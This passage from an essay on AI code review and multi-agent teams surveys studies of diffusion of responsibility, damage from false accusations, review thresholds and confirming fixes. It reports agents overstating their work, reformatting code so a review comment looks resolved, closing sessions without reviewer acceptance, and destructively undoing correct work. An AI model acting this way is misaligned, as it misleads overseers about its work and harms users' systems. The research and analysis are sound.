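| A named safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| A safety document written by the manager | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and safety document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
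| A single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The document described what the finished system had to achieve. Using only the safety lead or only the document gave uneven results, and only using both worked fairly reliably. In a third test, where agents wrote consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead was enough to bring Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent.

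Group chat nearly closed the sepsis gap for Mythos Preview but did nothing for Opus 4.6. Review didn't reliably help either, whether the reviewers were separate agents, the other coders or the manager, even though a coder couldn't finish a part until its reviewer approved it. It remained unreliable even when the prompt told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety also failed to close the gap. Review probably fell short because each approval still covered only one part, and the instruction to coders probably failed because telling everyone to be responsible doesn't settle who has to act.

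Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, after the finding in psychology that bystanders are less likely to help when others are present. A model read the sepsis transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, seen it miss patients and tried to fix it. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference between single agents and teams from 24 points to 4. Other things being equal, seeing the program miss patients without trying to fix it was associated with a score about 18 points lower than not seeing it, while seeing it and trying to fix it was associated with a score about 18 points higher.

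These are associations and may not be causal. A program that misses many patients gives agents more harm to see, and the annotating model had access to each run's final result, which could have influenced its labels. On the recommender, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the gap, so diffusion of responsibility is a weak explanation for that task, though a good one for the other.

*The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) describes a related problem with adding reviewers. It reports that just telling a model its peers agree makes it check less carefully, and that accuracy falls beyond a certain number of auditors. Some models worked out the right answer but gave the majority's answer instead.

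### Correct work damaged by a false accusation

The opposite failure is a creator that acts on a report when it shouldn't. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 365 tasks in which an agent had correct work, either its own or inherited from an earlier session. A message, file or other signal then wrongly identified that work as the cause of a later problem, without specifying what to change. The workspace held evidence supporting the work, but the facts needed to settle the matter were in outside systems the agent couldn't reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

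In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed an approved security certificate setting for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the setting even though it recognised that there was no replacement certificate and that the removal would turn off secure connections to the site. Three other models with the same evidence kept the setting and asked the certificate provider to check.

After each run, the researchers replayed events such as connections to the site and counted the work as damaged if any of them failed. The table shows eight of the 14 models, all running in Claude Code.

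| Model | Accepted the blame, at least partly | Damaged the work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 29.2% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |

Claude Opus 5 damaged the work more than twice as often as it accepted the blame. In 59% of the runs where it damaged the work, it had already cited the evidence supporting that work. A creator's written reply to a reviewer's finding therefore does not reliably predict how it will change the files.

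Agents were also somewhat worse at using the evidence when they had just finished the work themselves, which is when most reviews happen, but the average harm was slightly lower in those cases.

Mao and colleagues tested three remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 across four agent programs. Without a remedy, the two models together damaged 41.9% of the work. A rule that the agent needed new evidence it could check itself before undoing verified work cut this to 13.2%. A gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed again cut it to 11.9%. A version of the gate that switched on only when the transcript showed signs of a false confession or of ignored evidence cut it to 10.8%.

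The study didn't include justified accusations, so it can't show how many real repairs these safeguards would block. Its tasks are also harder than ordinary code review in one respect, because a coder can usually check a claim about its code by running something. Damage rates in such reviews are probably lower than the study found.

### What a false alarm costs

False alarms waste time, and they can also lead the creator to "fix" work that was already correct. Dastidar calculated that these changes can cancel out the benefit of a check. This risk increases as the creator gets better.

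This example uses the invented reviewer from the section on measures, which rejects 80% of wrong work and 10% of correct work, and a creator that repairs half of the wrong work sent back to it. The table shows the results for 1,000 pieces of work at two damage rates from Mao and colleagues' study, 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.

| | Creator right 80% of the time | Creator right 95% of the time |
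|---|---|---|
| Wrong pieces rejected | 160 | 40 |
| Wrong pieces repaired | 80 | 20 |
| Correct pieces rejected | 80 | 95 |
| Correct pieces damaged, at 48.2% | 39 | 46 |
| Net change in correct pieces, at 48.2% | +41 | −26 |
| Correct pieces damaged, at 12.5% | 10 | 12 |
| Net change in correct pieces, at 12.5% | +70 | +8 |

The same reviewer improves the weaker creator's results but, at the higher damage rate, worsens the better creator's, because a good creator leaves fewer errors to find and more correct work to reject by mistake.

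Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) express the same balance as a threshold in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*. If a repair attempt fixes wrong work with probability α and damages correct work with probability β, it helps only when the chance that the work is already correct is below α ÷ (α + β). Acting on a reviewer's rejections therefore helps only if their precision, the share of rejected work that is actually wrong, is above β ÷ (α + β).

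When α is 0.5, the reviewer needs a precision of 49% at the higher damage rate and 20% at the lower one. Its precision is 67% with the first creator and 30% with the second. Only about 22% of Claude Opus 5.5's rejections would have been right at the error rate in Cuadron and Gupta's chains of requests.

Ordinary reviews seem to cause much less damage than the accusations. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), a second pass over patches for SWE-bench Verified repaired 8 that had failed and broke 2 that had passed. It also changed 86 of the 405 patches that passed both before and after. Those edits had no harm or benefit that the tests could detect, but somebody may have to read and maintain them.

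Repeated rounds of unreliable feedback can also gradually make a system less accurate. Jin and colleagues found that average accuracy on medical image questions fell from 41.2% to 38.6% over five rounds.

### What makes a finding usable

A correct finding can still be useless to the creator. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) describes correct feedback that was too imprecise to act on or gave no direction for a fix. Some models also ignored or resisted good feedback. In *ReFlect* (2026), telling two older models what was wrong with their reasoning led to a correct answer in only 5% to 16% of cases, whatever form the feedback took.

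A failing case that the creator can run is probably the most useful thing a reviewer can supply. The creator can run it before changing anything to confirm that the fault exists, which protects correct work from mistaken reports, and run it again afterward to check the fix. Naming the failed tests raised repair rates in Cuadron and Gupta's experiments for much the same reason. In *ExecCritic* (2026), a generated test stays fixed while the creator revises its patch, so the creator can't pass by changing the test.

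The reviewer should also say where the fault is. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) uses feedback that gives the first critical error, the evidence from tools, the reason the claim fails and the point where correction should begin. The creator then reworks the solution from that point instead of starting again. But reviewers often get the location wrong. In Rahman and colleagues' tests on software runs, GPT-5.5 named the exact step of the first mistake 21.9% of the time and came within three steps 48.7% of the time. A reviewer should therefore probably report the failing case as a fact and the location as a suggestion.

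People may also be more likely to act on a comment that includes a ready-made fix. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments that AI reviewers left on open-source Python projects. People accepted or acted on 75.5% of the comments that included a code change they could apply directly, compared with 64.6% of the rest. Easy problems are more likely to come with a fix, so the fix itself may not explain the whole difference.

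The same study shows that findings without an owner often go unanswered. Developers left 15,652 comments unresolved, and only 1,056 of those received a reply. For the others, there is no record of whether anyone disagreed, postponed the work or never read the comment. Srinivasan and colleagues' safety lead is one solution, because it has a duty to act and permission to edit any file. The agent that finds a fault may then also repair it, so a team that wants separation of duties needs someone else to approve the repair.

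Finally, the number of repair rounds needs a limit. In a deliberate stress test by Wu and colleagues, which used an unsuitable repair prompt, a small model's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 70.0% to 11.6% after five forced rounds. Under favourable conditions, five rounds raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%, so no single limit suits every system.

A safer rule is to keep the old version unless the new one is clearly better. Wu and colleagues replaced the old version only if the new one got at least five more of the verifier's eight votes. This gave 74.2% in the stress test and 81.0% under favourable conditions. The rule avoided the collapse but gave up some of the possible gain.

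### Confirming that the fault is gone

A creator's claim to have fixed a problem isn't enough to close the finding. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined reports in which agents misdescribed their work, and 69.3% of these overstated how well the task had gone. One agent reported "All clean" after a formatting check had actually run, but a later check found an error.

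*AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives an example in which a function should reject every quantity that isn't positive, but a reviewer notices that it accepts −3. The creator first reformats the line, which makes the comment look outdated without fixing anything. The creator then changes the function to reject negative numbers, but it still accepts zero, so the reviewer's example is fixed and the fault is only partly repaired. A later version fixes both cases, but a change to another function then lets zero through again.

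Alenezi built 441 histories like this from small Python programs and compared ways of deciding whether the fault was gone.

| How the system decides that a fault is gone | Share of remaining faults wrongly marked as fixed |
|---|---|
| The commented line has changed | 73% |
| The reviewer's example passes | 37% |
| The reviewer's example and two other checks pass | 11% |

The last two methods reran their checks whenever relevant code changed. With three checks, this caught 80% of the cases in which a repaired fault came back, while a method that stopped checking after the first success caught none. Alenezi designed the partial fixes to pass the reviewer's example, so the percentages don't measure how common these mistakes are in real projects. The results still support the idea that a reviewer should turn a finding into several checks and keep them after the repair.

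### Should a reviewer block release or only advise?

The case for letting reviewers block work is that its creators can ignore advice. In Cynthia and colleagues' data, developers marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, compared with 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. These rates are an imperfect measure of repairs because a developer can close a comment without fixing anything, or fix the problem and leave the comment open. Whether a serious fault gets fixed shouldn't depend on somebody choosing to respond. In CMIP-Forge, for example, the worker closed sessions without its reviewers' acceptance. Blocking matters most before actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a payment or deleting data.

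The argument for letting a reviewer advise rather than veto is that the reviewer may be wrong or may not know why the work looks as it does. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 112, the developers explained that the code was intentional, and in 67 that the suggestion was incorrect. In another 114, they had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. A reviewer with a veto would have held up work in many of the cases in the first two groups, and a creator under pressure to satisfy the reviewer might have changed correct code. Nguyen and Tran kept their experimental checker advisory for this reason.

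After at most five revisions, *ExecCritic* lets the creator submit a patch that fails the generated test if the test looks wrong. This avoids forcing a bad change but also gives the creator the final decision about its own work. *CP-Agent*, a system for competitive programming, instead looks for more evidence when results conflict. In one of its 2026 test cases, a correct solution failed several faulty generated tests. The agent ran a second kind of check, found no real counterexample and kept the solution.

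Blocking release also carries a different risk from ordering a change, since a mistaken block delays the work while someone checks it, whereas a mistaken order can make correct work wrong. I would therefore let a reviewer block when it has a reproducible failing case or when the next action can't be undone, and treat its other findings as advice that a named owner has to answer. The creator should be free to answer a block with evidence instead of an edit. Blocking can't replace ownership, however, since Srinivasan and colleagues' teams had to get approval for every part and still delivered unsafe systems.
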